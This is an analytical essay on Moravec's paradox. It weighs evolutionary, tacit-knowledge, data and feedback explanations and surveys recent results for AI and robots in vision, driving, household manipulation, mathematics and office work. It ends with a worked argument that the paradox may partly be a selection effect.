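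Two years later the forecast looks good. Mathematics has advanced very quickly, and Binder recounts that Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude models in November 2026. Newman (2026) writes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that virtually all of the visible progress in AI is in knowledge work, and that people have no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try. Management is harder to judge, because Erdil expected managers to keep their jobs and get more done with AI's help. But the forecast's success is only modest evidence for the evolutionary theory, because someone who looked only at how much training data each job offers would also have expected faster progress in programming than in plumbing.

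### Knowing more than one can tell

Perception may also be hard to copy because people can tell programmers very little about how they see. Minsky argued that people are least aware of what their minds do best. He thought the ordinary idea of a self makes this worse, because someone who wonders how sight works can settle for the answer that the self looks out through the eyes.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made a similar point in 1966, writing that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was driving, a skill that theory about cars cannot replace. Such tacit knowledge is knowing how to do something without being able to state the rules. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) applied the idea to computers and jobs. Programmers must give a conventional program explicit instructions, so they cannot write one for a task that no one can explain.

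Autor, an economist, divided tasks differently from Moravec's explanation. He counted persuasion and creativity among the tasks that are hard for computers, along with manual work such as cleaning. He expected computers to replace mostly the routine office and production work in between.

One reader of Erdil's essay gave a simpler reason why people underrate these skills, which is that nobody remembers learning them in the first years of life. Another replied that people call a skill easy when nearly everyone becomes good at it with ordinary effort, whether or not they remember the effort.

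Even for early AI, people's unawareness of how they perceive and move can't fully explain why these skills were harder to copy. Strong chess players often can't say why a move feels right, but Shannon could still devise a method for playing chess because it searched through moves and replies instead of relying on such feelings. Programmers need people to explain how they do a task only when there is no other way to program it.

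Learning from examples weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation much further. Nobody ever wrote down adequate rules for recognizing a cat, but programs that learn from labelled photographs don't need them. Tacit knowledge explains quite well why programmers struggled for decades to make computers see. It explains much less well why robots still lag, since a learning program only needs a record of people using their knowledge. Such records are common for grammar, because people create one whenever they write, but rare for physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

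### A hundred thousand years of reading

Language model developers started with an enormous amount of text. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist, of which the biggest models use tens of trillions. A single passage provides many exercises, because a model can predict each next token and compare its prediction with the actual text.

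Robots have no equivalent public stock of data. In a typical exercise, the model receives camera pictures and the robot's current state, and has to predict the next movement. Somebody first has to record the right movement, usually by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task such as folding a shirt. Every hour of data requires a robot and an operator. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching. Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

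Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. A rough check supports this, since reading 300 tokens a minute without a break for 100,000 years comes to about 16 trillion tokens. The largest set of teleoperation data, by contrast, contained about one year. Goldberg told an interviewer in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that "every eight hours of work gives you just eight more hours of data."

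He also considered two shortcuts, video and simulation. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but working out a hand's precise movements in three dimensions from a flat picture is extremely difficult. Simulated robots can practise without limit, which works well for walking, flying and even backflips. It works badly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a glass of water fall.

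That contrast is hard to reconcile with the evolutionary explanation. Animals walked long before human hands evolved, so walking ought to be the harder skill to copy. The data explanation easily accounts for the contrast, since simulation gives developers plenty of useful practice data for walking and much less for handling objects.

Some robotics companies think the data problem is on its way out. A heading in Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, announces that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding more than 10,000 a week. It also found that a model's error in predicting the next action follows a simple formula:

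L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error, D is the amount of data, and D_c and α are constants for a given task. Doubling the data divides the error by 2^α, however much data there already is. This helps the company, because it can estimate how much the error would fall with more data. It also seems to conflict with the heading, because data is still a limit if more of it reduces the error, though the company can spend money to get more.

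In April 2026 Generalist had over half a million hours of data, all from people wearing inexpensive devices during various activities. After training on this data, the model needed about one hour of robot data for each task. On tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, the average success rate was 19% with no training on the large collection, 64% for the 2025 model and 99% for the new one. The new model also had better algorithms, so data doesn't account for all of the rise from 64% to 99%. The rise from 19% to 64% is stronger evidence that the data helped, because it compares versions of the same model with and without the earlier training.

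Recording people is much cheaper than recording robots, and others are doing it on a larger scale. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a Chinese clothing factory that pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear head cameras. The retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours in two years with help from up to 600,000 people. *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) presents a million hours of video of human activity. The chip company NVIDIA has another million hours and has released a tenth of them, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026).

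| Collection | Hours | Years, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset, 2025 (Goldberg) | About 9,000 | 1 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | Over 500,000 | Over 57 |
| NVIDIA, November 2026 (O’Shei) | 1 million | 114 |
| JD's target for 2028 (易) | 10 million | 1,141 |
| Text and images for a large model (Goldberg) | About 880 million | 100,000 |

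These collections differ in what they record. Video of a person's hands shows what the hands do but not how hard they press, and a robot's gripper has different joints and limits. O'Shei notes that NVIDIA also tracked the position of the head and hands, which makes the movements easier to translate to a robot. By September 2026, Goldberg had raised his figure for robot data to between 10 and 100 years in an interview with Scallan (2026), *Combining cultures, from code to canvas*, but he still considered the gap massive.

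*Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay from 2025, attributes the growth in robot data to cheaper equipment. A kit with four robot arms now costs about as much as a single arm used to, and hand-held tools let people record a task with no robot present. The essay predicts that data will "eventually" solve robotics, but that robots will need their own practice once human demonstrations run out.

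Another reply is that hours are a poor measure of training data. In 虎嗅's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), a discussion among people at Chinese robotics companies, Peng Pai says that many targets of a million hours or more are just conversions from language-model tokens, and that nobody can yet confirm or refute those conversions. Peng says a robot may learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres of empty road but a good deal from one plastic bag at a busy market crossing.

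A five-year-old who can fold a towel has had only five years of experience, so the task itself can't require 100,000 years of it. Goldberg's estimate measures the gap between two collections of data, and nobody knows how much of that gap robots have to close. Erdil thinks machines can make up for worse learning algorithms by training on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. If so, the two explanations are compatible, since evolution may explain why a child needs so little data, and the shortage of recordings may explain why robots have not made up the difference.

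At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six roboticists debated whether data would be enough. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) wrote up the debate in *Data will solve robotics and automation*. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus argued that mathematical models of the physics break down outside controlled settings, and that robots need experience to adapt. Her group records people's gaze and fingertip pressure as they chop vegetables, which provides information about touch that ordinary video lacks. Leslie Kaelbling replied that without models "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't."

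Goldberg wants to combine the two, using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data this way in four years of sorting packages. In a 2026 talk (雷峰网, *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？*), he observed that Tesla has about 50 times as much driving data as Waymo, but Waymo's cars often do better on measures such as how often a person has to take over. He conceded that Waymo's laser sensors might explain this.

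### Answers a computer can check

A program can also improve without human examples if its attempts can be checked automatically. A chess program can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won each game. In mathematics, a program can attempt a proof and have a proof checker such as Lean accept or reject it. Software often comes with tests, which can check code that a program writes. In each case, training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely.

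Narayanan suggests that a lack of such checks may explain the limits of AI reasoning elsewhere. A program could write millions of legal arguments, but there is no immediate and accurate way to check which ones are good. Lawyers could mark them, but this would be slow and expensive, and they would often disagree. His suggestion fits the early history quite well, since Minsky's well-defined problems were those with a systematic way to check a proposed solution.

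A robot can check some of its work, because a camera can often show whether a box is folded, but each attempt is slow. Generalist's robot folds a box in about 12 seconds, so it could make at most about 7,000 attempts a day and would need about 140 days to make a million. More robots would help, but each one costs money and needs boxes to fold. A simulator is much faster, but it often produces wrong results for handling objects, which is worse than producing no results.

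In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder still expects robotics to follow the path of language models, first by imitating people on a large scale and then by practising in simulation. This would work only if simulators became accurate enough to reward the right movements. They already are for some tasks, such as walking, but a good simulator supplies both data and feedback, so it is hard to tell whether a lack of data or a lack of feedback had been holding robots back.

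### Where the explanations disagree

Four tasks help to separate the explanations. "Early" and "late" here are relative to other tasks, and the evolutionary row uses Erdil's version.

| Explanation | Language | Face recognition | Legal argument | Folding clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Early: a new skill | Late: old and valuable | Early: a new skill | Late: depends on old skills |
| Unawareness | Late: speakers can't state all the rules | Late: people can't say how they do it | Mixed: written law, unwritten judgement | Late: hard to put into words |
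| Data | Early: abundant text | Early: many labelled photographs | Early: many written cases | Late: few recordings |
| Feedback | Late: no automatic test of a good conversation | Early: the label gives the answer | Late: no quick, reliable test | Late: each attempt is slow |

These explanations all make the same prediction about folding clothes, a favourite example of Moravec's paradox, so it can't help us choose between them. Face recognition is more informative because computers became good at it in the 2010s, several years before they could hold a fluent conversation. Erdil's theory implies the opposite order, and the unawareness explanation gives no reason to expect success at either. Fluent chatbots are also evidence against the feedback explanation, at least as an account of how machines first learn a skill, because they learned most of their language by imitating text.

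The data explanation fits both of these cases. Its main test is legal argument, where there is plenty to read but no automatic way to tell whether an argument is good. Narayanan still counted law among the unsolved problems in 2026. If AI comes to argue cases as well as good lawyers without some new way of checking its work, that would weaken the feedback explanation. If it keeps falling short despite having whole law libraries to learn from, that would weaken both the data explanation and Erdil's.

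## How far machines have come in seeing, moving, handling and reasoning

In 1988, Moravec wrote that computers could not match a one-year-old at perception and mobility. Progress since then has been uneven. Machines are now good at naming what is in a photograph and at driving around a city, but they still often fail to put a bowl in a microwave. Their record in reasoning is uneven too, even though Moravec considered reasoning easier for computers.

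### Naming what is in a photograph

The big advance in image recognition came in 2012, at an annual contest called ImageNet. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog, with five guesses for each photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton describe the winning program in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). All five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

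The program was a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers. Its first layer repeated small calculations across the picture to pick out edges and patches of colour, much like the operators in Moravec's 1976 essay. Later layers combined the results into larger patterns. Nobody chose these calculations or supplied models like Roberts's cube and wedge. The network started with about 60 million random numbers, and training gradually adjusted them to reduce its errors on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

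Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Together the cards performed at most about three trillion operations a second, roughly the speed Moravec had attributed to Deep Blue. Networks of this kind date from the 1980s, so the timing fits the computing claim quite well, although such a large collection of labelled photographs was also new.

### Puzzles for young children

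Seeing involves more than naming what is in a picture. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested general AI models such as Gemini and GPT on 388 picture puzzles based on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. In one puzzle, tangled lines run from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model has to work out which bin each item leads to. In others, it has to count the blocks in a stack or choose the piece that completes a pattern.

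Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The widest gap was in counting stacked blocks when some hide others. The adults got all of these right, and the best model got about a fifth right.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children from one school, 20 each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini scored higher than the average three-year-old but about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds. Most of the other models scored lower than the three-year-olds.

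Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn the picture into words and then reason about the words. In the puzzle with the bins, Gemini described each line's route as a series of turns, lost track at a crossing, and matched the cup to the apple core's bin. A person follows the line by eye. *KidVis* (2026), which tests models on ten kinds of child-level visual task, also finds a large gap between models and people, and presents this as confirming Moravec's paradox in vision.

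Newer models have closed most of the gap on BabyVision. A table accompanying the Chinese model *Kimi K3* lists five models with scores between 81.2% and 90.5%. These models could write and run Python programs during the test and the adults could not, so the two groups didn't take quite the same test. Still, a model that writes a program to trace a line does find the right bin.

Results like these go out of date within months. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI reports that the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks, GPT-5.4, was right 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

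*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested six general models on 34 visual skills in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra did best overall.

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Reading documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Reading printed text | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
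| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |

Astra is much better than people at mathematics and much worse at recognizing and finding things, which looks a lot like Moravec's paradox inside a single model. But Rasheed and colleagues deliberately favored tests on which current models still do poorly, so the table probably makes machine vision look worse than it usually is. The human scores also come from different groups of people.

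Astra was weakest where the answer had to be geometrically exact. Its best reconstruction of a scene from several pictures had about 2.3 times the error of a specialist program. When it worked with an image generator to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, the edited picture showed five pins instead of four. To handle objects, a robot needs accurate distances far more than a plausible description, but it can get those distances from the specialist program.

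Video is another weak point, at least for somewhat older models. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) found that models including Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly at retrieving the right frame from a video. Some did worse than chance, whereas people beat chance on every task.

None of this directly tests Moravec's claim, because a one-year-old can't do these puzzles either. They require understanding a question, and some are close to the analogy problems that Evans's program solved in the 1960s. A one-year-old uses sight to recognize a parent, notice a step or reach for a spoon. The puzzles are good evidence that models can lack some basic visual abilities, but a model that fails a maze on paper might still see a room well enough to cross it.

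### Driving in cities and on freeways

Driving combines sight and movement in an open domain, where other people act unpredictably. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen areas of the United States. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over the same distance.

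Waymo did this analysis itself, so some caution is needed, but the analysis covers years of ordinary service and is much better evidence than a demonstration. It also compares the cars with adult drivers, a higher standard than the abilities of a toddler. By this measure, machines have passed adults at one demanding task of perception and movement.

Waymo's cars still make mistakes that few people would make. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways after three drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). The department had already restricted the cars after similar incidents in May, and it said the company's corrections had not prevented more. Waymo then paused its freeway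 rides in other states too, though Technopolis News reports that its taxis continued to run on ordinary streets.

A car might enter a closure because it fails to detect the cones, which would be a failure of perception. It might also detect them but misjudge what they mean. That would be a failure of common sense, and would support Narayanan's view that open domains are the real difficulty. In either case, the crash figures are compatible with the freeway ban, because a driver can be very safe on average and still handle a rare situation badly.

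### Running and finding the way

Legged robots have improved quickly. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half marathon in Beijing, and most did not finish. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, falling once and changing batteries three times. People ran alongside the robots to guide or steady them. The fastest man in the human race took a little over an hour. At the 2026 race, a robot built by the phone maker Honor won in about 50 minutes, several minutes faster than the human world record, although people still controlled many of the other robots remotely.

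At the Stanford Cart's pace of 30 metres in five hours, a half marathon would have taken nearly five months. The comparison slightly favours the robots in the race, because they ran on a closed road while the Cart had to find its way around chairs. A fast time shows that a robot has strong motors and can keep its balance, but it is much weaker evidence that the robot can step over toys or climb onto a sofa, which is closer to what a small child does all day.

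Finding the way indoors is a separate skill. In one of the tests by Rasheed and colleagues, a model controls a simulated robot in a home and has to get within a metre of a named object. The model sees pictures from the robot's viewpoint but has no map, and it picks its next moves from a short list of actions. Astra succeeded 78% of the time, and the other five models between 48% and 70%. In one attempt, Astra ran into an obstacle, backed up, went around it and reached a pillow that none of the other models reached. The test leaves out walking, which is most of what a half marathon tests.

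### Chores in a simulated kitchen

Progress in handling objects has been slower. In 2018 two robots in Singapore assembled an IKEA chair, but they took more than 20 minutes, and people had programmed them for the job. The Economist's *IKEA furniture and the limits of AI* noted that a person could do it in a fraction of the time, and called it "a fundamental truth" that physical dexterity is computationally harder than playing Go.

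Developers now usually train one model on recordings of many tasks. Such a model is called a vision-language-action model because it takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. One common test is *RoboCasa365* (2026), a set of simulated kitchens with 365 household tasks for a robot with one arm on a wheeled base. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) explains that developers usually test a model on 50 of the tasks. Eighteen need a single skill, such as opening a drawer, and the other 32 need several steps. Half of those 32 do not appear in the demonstrations that the models learn from.

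*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compares several models on 20 of the longer tasks, which all require the robot to move around and handle objects.

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0 | 2% |
| π0.5 | 4% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 9% |
| RLDX-1 | 14% |
| Xiaomi Robotics 1 | 45% |
| An AI agent directing robot models | 49% |

The progress is striking, but even the paper's own system, shown in the last row, fails about half the time. On two tasks with a real robot, it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 5 of 20 for a simpler version.

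These results come mostly from developers. RoboCasa's maintainers re-tested one model, and *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) gives the results by task. The model succeeded in 354 of 1,500 attempts, or 23.6%. It moved an object from the sink to the counter 97% of the time and opened the head of a stand mixer 80% of the time, but it turned off the stove only 13% of the time and never succeeded in fetching toasted bread.

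The average for the single skills works out at 48%, and for the longer tasks at about 10%. A simple calculation explains most of this difference. If a robot completes each step with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.48 and three steps:

0.48³ ≈ 0.11

Some of the tasks have as many as fifteen steps. A robot that couldn't notice and correct its mistakes would have to succeed at each step more than 99% of the time to finish all fifteen nine times out of ten. People constantly correct their mistakes, such as by picking up a spoon they have dropped.

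The failures in *RoboCasa365* are mostly small physical errors. One of its models placed the bowl on the edge of the microwave or let go of it too early. It could pick up a pan but could not reliably tip the food onto a plate. Among single skills, turning off the stove and closing a blender lid had the worst results because they require precision. The same model could do well after training on demonstrations of the test tasks, and it successfully sorted bottles for recycling 87% of the time.

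### Unfamiliar homes and outside help

A household robot has to work in homes it has never seen. According to the *Auriga Technical Report*, the standard ranking is based on tests of robot models in the same 2,500 simulated kitchens used to train them. Tests of AI agents, by contrast, use ten new kitchens with different layouts and objects. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) reports that two robot models, one of them π0.5, did worse when given unfamiliar objects and a different starting position. Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.5, had its robots clean kitchens and bedrooms in real homes that were not in the training data. The company ran these trials itself, but they show that such models can work outside a laboratory at least some of the time.

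The simulation also gives the agents a map of exact positions, the program code that decides whether they have succeeded, and a running report on the conditions that code checks, such as whether a tap is off. A robot in a real kitchen would get none of this help.

Another approach uses a general AI model with no training in the test environment. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash controlled a robot's arm, gripper and base in simulated kitchens, and succeeded in 53 of 240 attempts (22%) across 24 tasks. That rate is low, but impressive for a model not trained on those kitchens.

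Scores can also be misleading when they give credit for partial progress. *Pixel* (2026) has a task in which a robot vacuums spilled debris from a dining table. Its score reaches 0.625 once the table is clean, 0.75 when it puts the vacuum cleaner back and 1 when it switches the vacuum off. A robot can therefore score 75% while leaving the vacuum running, which an owner would consider a failure, although the scoring is still a fair way to compare robots with each other.

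Robots get the best results when their job is narrower. The company Generalist reports a 99% success rate on tasks such as folding boxes. That reliability at a practised job is valuable in a factory, but it doesn't mean the robot could make toast in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Moravec (2000) recalled in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that buyers of industrial robots rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. They wanted at least six months between mistakes. A household robot that did ten chores a day would do about 1,800 in six months, so it would have to succeed more than 99.9% of the time to meet that standard. In the same essay, Moravec wrote that "universal robots", which could be programmed for almost any simple chore, might arrive by 2010.

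### Brooks on the missing sense of touch

*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, September 2025) argued that the money going into training humanoid robots would not make them dexterous. Many companies were hoping that robots would learn to use their hands from videos of people, but Brooks argued that video leaves out touch, which human dexterity depends on. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, which detect, for example, when an object starts to slip. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Brooks called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

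He also argued that earlier successes with learning from data built on existing engineering. Speech recognition, for example, relied on decades of work on recording and compressing the human voice. Engineers have no comparable tradition of recording touch, so nobody knows which measurements a robot should learn from. This problem is more than a shortage of data, because a million more hours of video would not supply the missing information.

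One of his examples is an experiment in which a person picks up a match and lights it, which normally takes about seven seconds. With numb fingertips, the same person fumbles badly and takes about four times as long. This is good evidence that touch matters, but the person still lights the match, which suggests that sight can replace touch for some purposes, although the task takes much longer.

Teleoperation is a similar counterexample, because people can fold a shirt by controlling a robot remotely, often without feeling the cloth. Brooks could reply that these operators have spent their lives touching shirts, so they can guess from a picture how the cloth will behave, while a robot that learned only from pictures would lack that experience. But the robot could still learn to copy the operators' movements from recordings, which show what they did without touch.

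Generalist's results are probably the strongest evidence against Brooks, because its model learned mostly from recordings of people. The simulated kitchens are also evidence against him, since the best systems complete nearly half of the longer tasks with a robot that has cameras and a sense of its own joints but no skin. But Brooks uses "dexterity" to mean what a whole hand can do, such as finding a key in a pocket, and folding a box with a simple gripper is far short of that. None of these results show a robot with that kind of dexterity. His prediction also concerned today's humanoids, so someone could accept it and still expect robots with better skin to succeed.

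### Proofs and office work

Moravec's comparison put machines at an adult level in reasoning, and in mathematics they have far surpassed that level. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's hundreds of smaller results, AI systems settled several famous questions in theoretical computer science in the autumn of 2026. In its September announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI had already credited the model with helping to solve long-open problems.

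One of these questions concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and many other results relied on it. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis with AI. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of the faster method without human input. In November, the two companies released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

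All of this is reasoning in closed domains, and models have done less well at open-ended office work. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average in the October round.

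In the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 did best with 82%, compared with 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of standard tests. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. The study was small and covered only one organization's tasks, and an employee of a research group is a higher standard than a typical adult. But the weaknesses it found are in judgement, which proof checkers cannot provide.

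Results from larger tests are consistent with this. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and web apps. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. The best model met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. On the spreadsheet tasks in *GDP.xlsx* (2026), the best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 38.3% of attempts, and the median was 19.3%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these scores may not stay low for long.

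None of this work needs a body, so the difficulty of moving and handling objects can't explain why models fail at it. Some of the projects, such as those in graphic design, require good vision. But a model can read every cell of a spreadsheet exactly, and poor vision is unlikely to explain a badly planned research project.

### What still holds of the 1988 observation

Moravec's claim about reasoning is even more true now than when he made it. Machines now easily surpass adults at checkers and intelligence test problems.

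Moravec's claim about mobility no longer holds as he wrote it. Driverless cars travel through cities more safely than adult drivers, and a robot can outrun any person. A one-year-old is still better at some kinds of movement, such as climbing over furniture in an unfamiliar room, but has only just begun to walk.

Machines recognize objects, read and drive well enough that "difficult or impossible" no longer fairly describes machine vision in general. They are still worse than people at counting, at finding things in three dimensions and probably at following events in a video. It is hard to say whether they see better than a one-year-old, because the tests use questions that a one-year-old couldn't understand.

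Moravec's observation holds best for handling objects, although his sentence mentions only perception and mobility. Even here the comparison with a child needs care, because no one-year-old can turn off a stove or fold a box. But a one-year-old can pick up almost any small object in almost any room, without hundreds of demonstrations, and try again after dropping it. Robots still do this unreliably, and the *RoboCasa365* results suggest that difficulty with precise movements and with recovering from mistakes is a large part of the reason.

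The historical claim that machines mastered reasoning before perception and movement still holds for formal reasoning, but in open domains the order has been different. Waymo's cars were already safer than human drivers when no model could do a researcher's ordinary tasks to Epoch AI's standard.

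## Whether the pattern comes from which tasks researchers study

In 2026 AI systems settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, while robots failed to fetch toast in a simulated kitchen. Contrasts like this make the general rule, that what is hard for people is easy for machines and the reverse, seem plausible. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan argues that it is really a selection effect, a pattern that comes from which cases people looked at and not from the cases as a whole. He sorts tasks into four groups:

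| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe, judging how bright an image is | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs, deciphering lost scripts |

Researchers find soccer interesting because people show that it is possible and machines still can't do it well. Companies invest in web search because it helps people do something they are bad at. Tic-tac-toe gets little attention because any programmer can write a program that plays it. Narayanan thinks serious researchers also avoid trying to predict hit songs, because there has been essentially no progress on it. If people discuss only tasks like soccer and web search, they will find that the tasks that are harder for people are easier for machines, whether or not that is true of tasks in general.

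### A correlation from unrelated numbers

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every task has two scores between 0 and 1, X for its difficulty for people and Y for its difficulty for machines. If all values are equally likely and X and Y are independent, their correlation is zero. But among only the tasks that score above one half on one scale and below one half on the other, the correlation is −0.75.

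1. Half of the remaining tasks have a low X and half have a high X, so X is still spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its mean is 1/2 and its variance is 1/12. The same is true of Y.
2. Among tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, X averages 3/4 and Y averages 1/4. X and Y are still independent within this group, so their product averages 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. The other group gives the same answer with X and Y swapped.
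3. The covariance is the average product minus the product of the means: 3/16 − (1/2 × 1/2) = −1/16.
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, which here is 1/12: (−1/16) ÷ (1/12) = −0.75.

The correlation of −0.75 comes entirely from discarding tasks, so it isn't strong evidence for the general rule, as a correlation of that size normally would be. It would be just as strong if the rule were badly wrong. Suppose 90% of all tasks were easy for both or hard for both, with scores still spread evenly within each group. The correlation across all tasks would then be +0.6, but across the tasks that people discuss it would still be −0.75.

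The selection doesn't have to be complete either. If people discuss a fraction q of the dull tasks and all of the interesting ones, the correlation is:

r = −0.75 × (1 − q) / (1 + q)

The result is about −0.61 if researchers discuss one dull task in ten, and −0.25 if they discuss half of them. So the argument is strongest if researchers neglect most of the tasks in both dull groups.

### Did researchers ignore what was hard for both?

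Researchers probably neglected tasks that are easy for both people and machines, at least as topics of discussion, but it is much less clear that they neglected tasks that are hard for both. In the 1950s, championship chess was hard for people and far beyond any computer. Researchers worked on it for forty years, and it became a standard example of something hard for people and easy for machines only because they succeeded.

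Mathematics is a more recent example. An open problem is hard for people almost by definition, and until recently machines couldn't solve most of them either. AI companies worked on them anyway. *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a long-standing problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reprints a list of solved problems that includes new limits on how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space and the disproof of a long-standing conjecture of the mathematician Alain Connes.

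This weakens Narayanan's argument but doesn't defeat it. If researchers neglect only the tasks that are easy for both humans and AI, and study the other three groups equally, each mean is 7/12. The covariance is −1/36 and each variance is 11/144, so the correlation is −4/11, or about −0.36. Selection can still create a negative correlation, but one about half as strong.

Another possible reason to leave out hit songs is that nobody can predict them reliably, so they may not show how people and machines compare. *AI Snake Oil Exercises and discussion prompts* (2024), a set of questions for readers of Narayanan's book with Sayash Kapoor, describes intrinsic limits to prediction that apply to people and AI alike. It seems reasonable to restrict the rule to tasks that at least some people can do. But by symmetry, dropping only the tasks that are hard for both also produces a correlation of −0.36,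 so a defender of the general rule would have to subtract this built-in effect before claiming any support.

Narayanan gives another example of tasks that are hard for both people and AI, which is the thousands of problems that computer scientists have proved to be NP-complete. He says there are "strong mathematical reasons to think they will forever be hard for AI". A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and if a quick way of solving it would give a quick way of solving every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. So either all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly or none can. Most computer scientists expect that none can, but nobody has proved it, and this open question is known as P versus NP.

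Expectations of this kind can be wrong. In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about one NP-complete problem, 3-SAT. The refutation does not establish that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, and it doesn't help anyone solve actual problems yet. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, too many to fit in any computer's memory.

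Large NP-complete problems are therefore about as hard in practice as they were when Narayanan wrote, but no one has proved that they will stay hard "forever". They are also a poor example of problems researchers neglect, since one of them, 3-SAT, is among the most studied problems in computer science. NP-completeness describes how difficulty grows with a problem's size, so a particular puzzle can still be easy. Sudoku is NP-complete if the grid can be any size, yet a computer solves an ordinary newspaper Sudoku in an instant.

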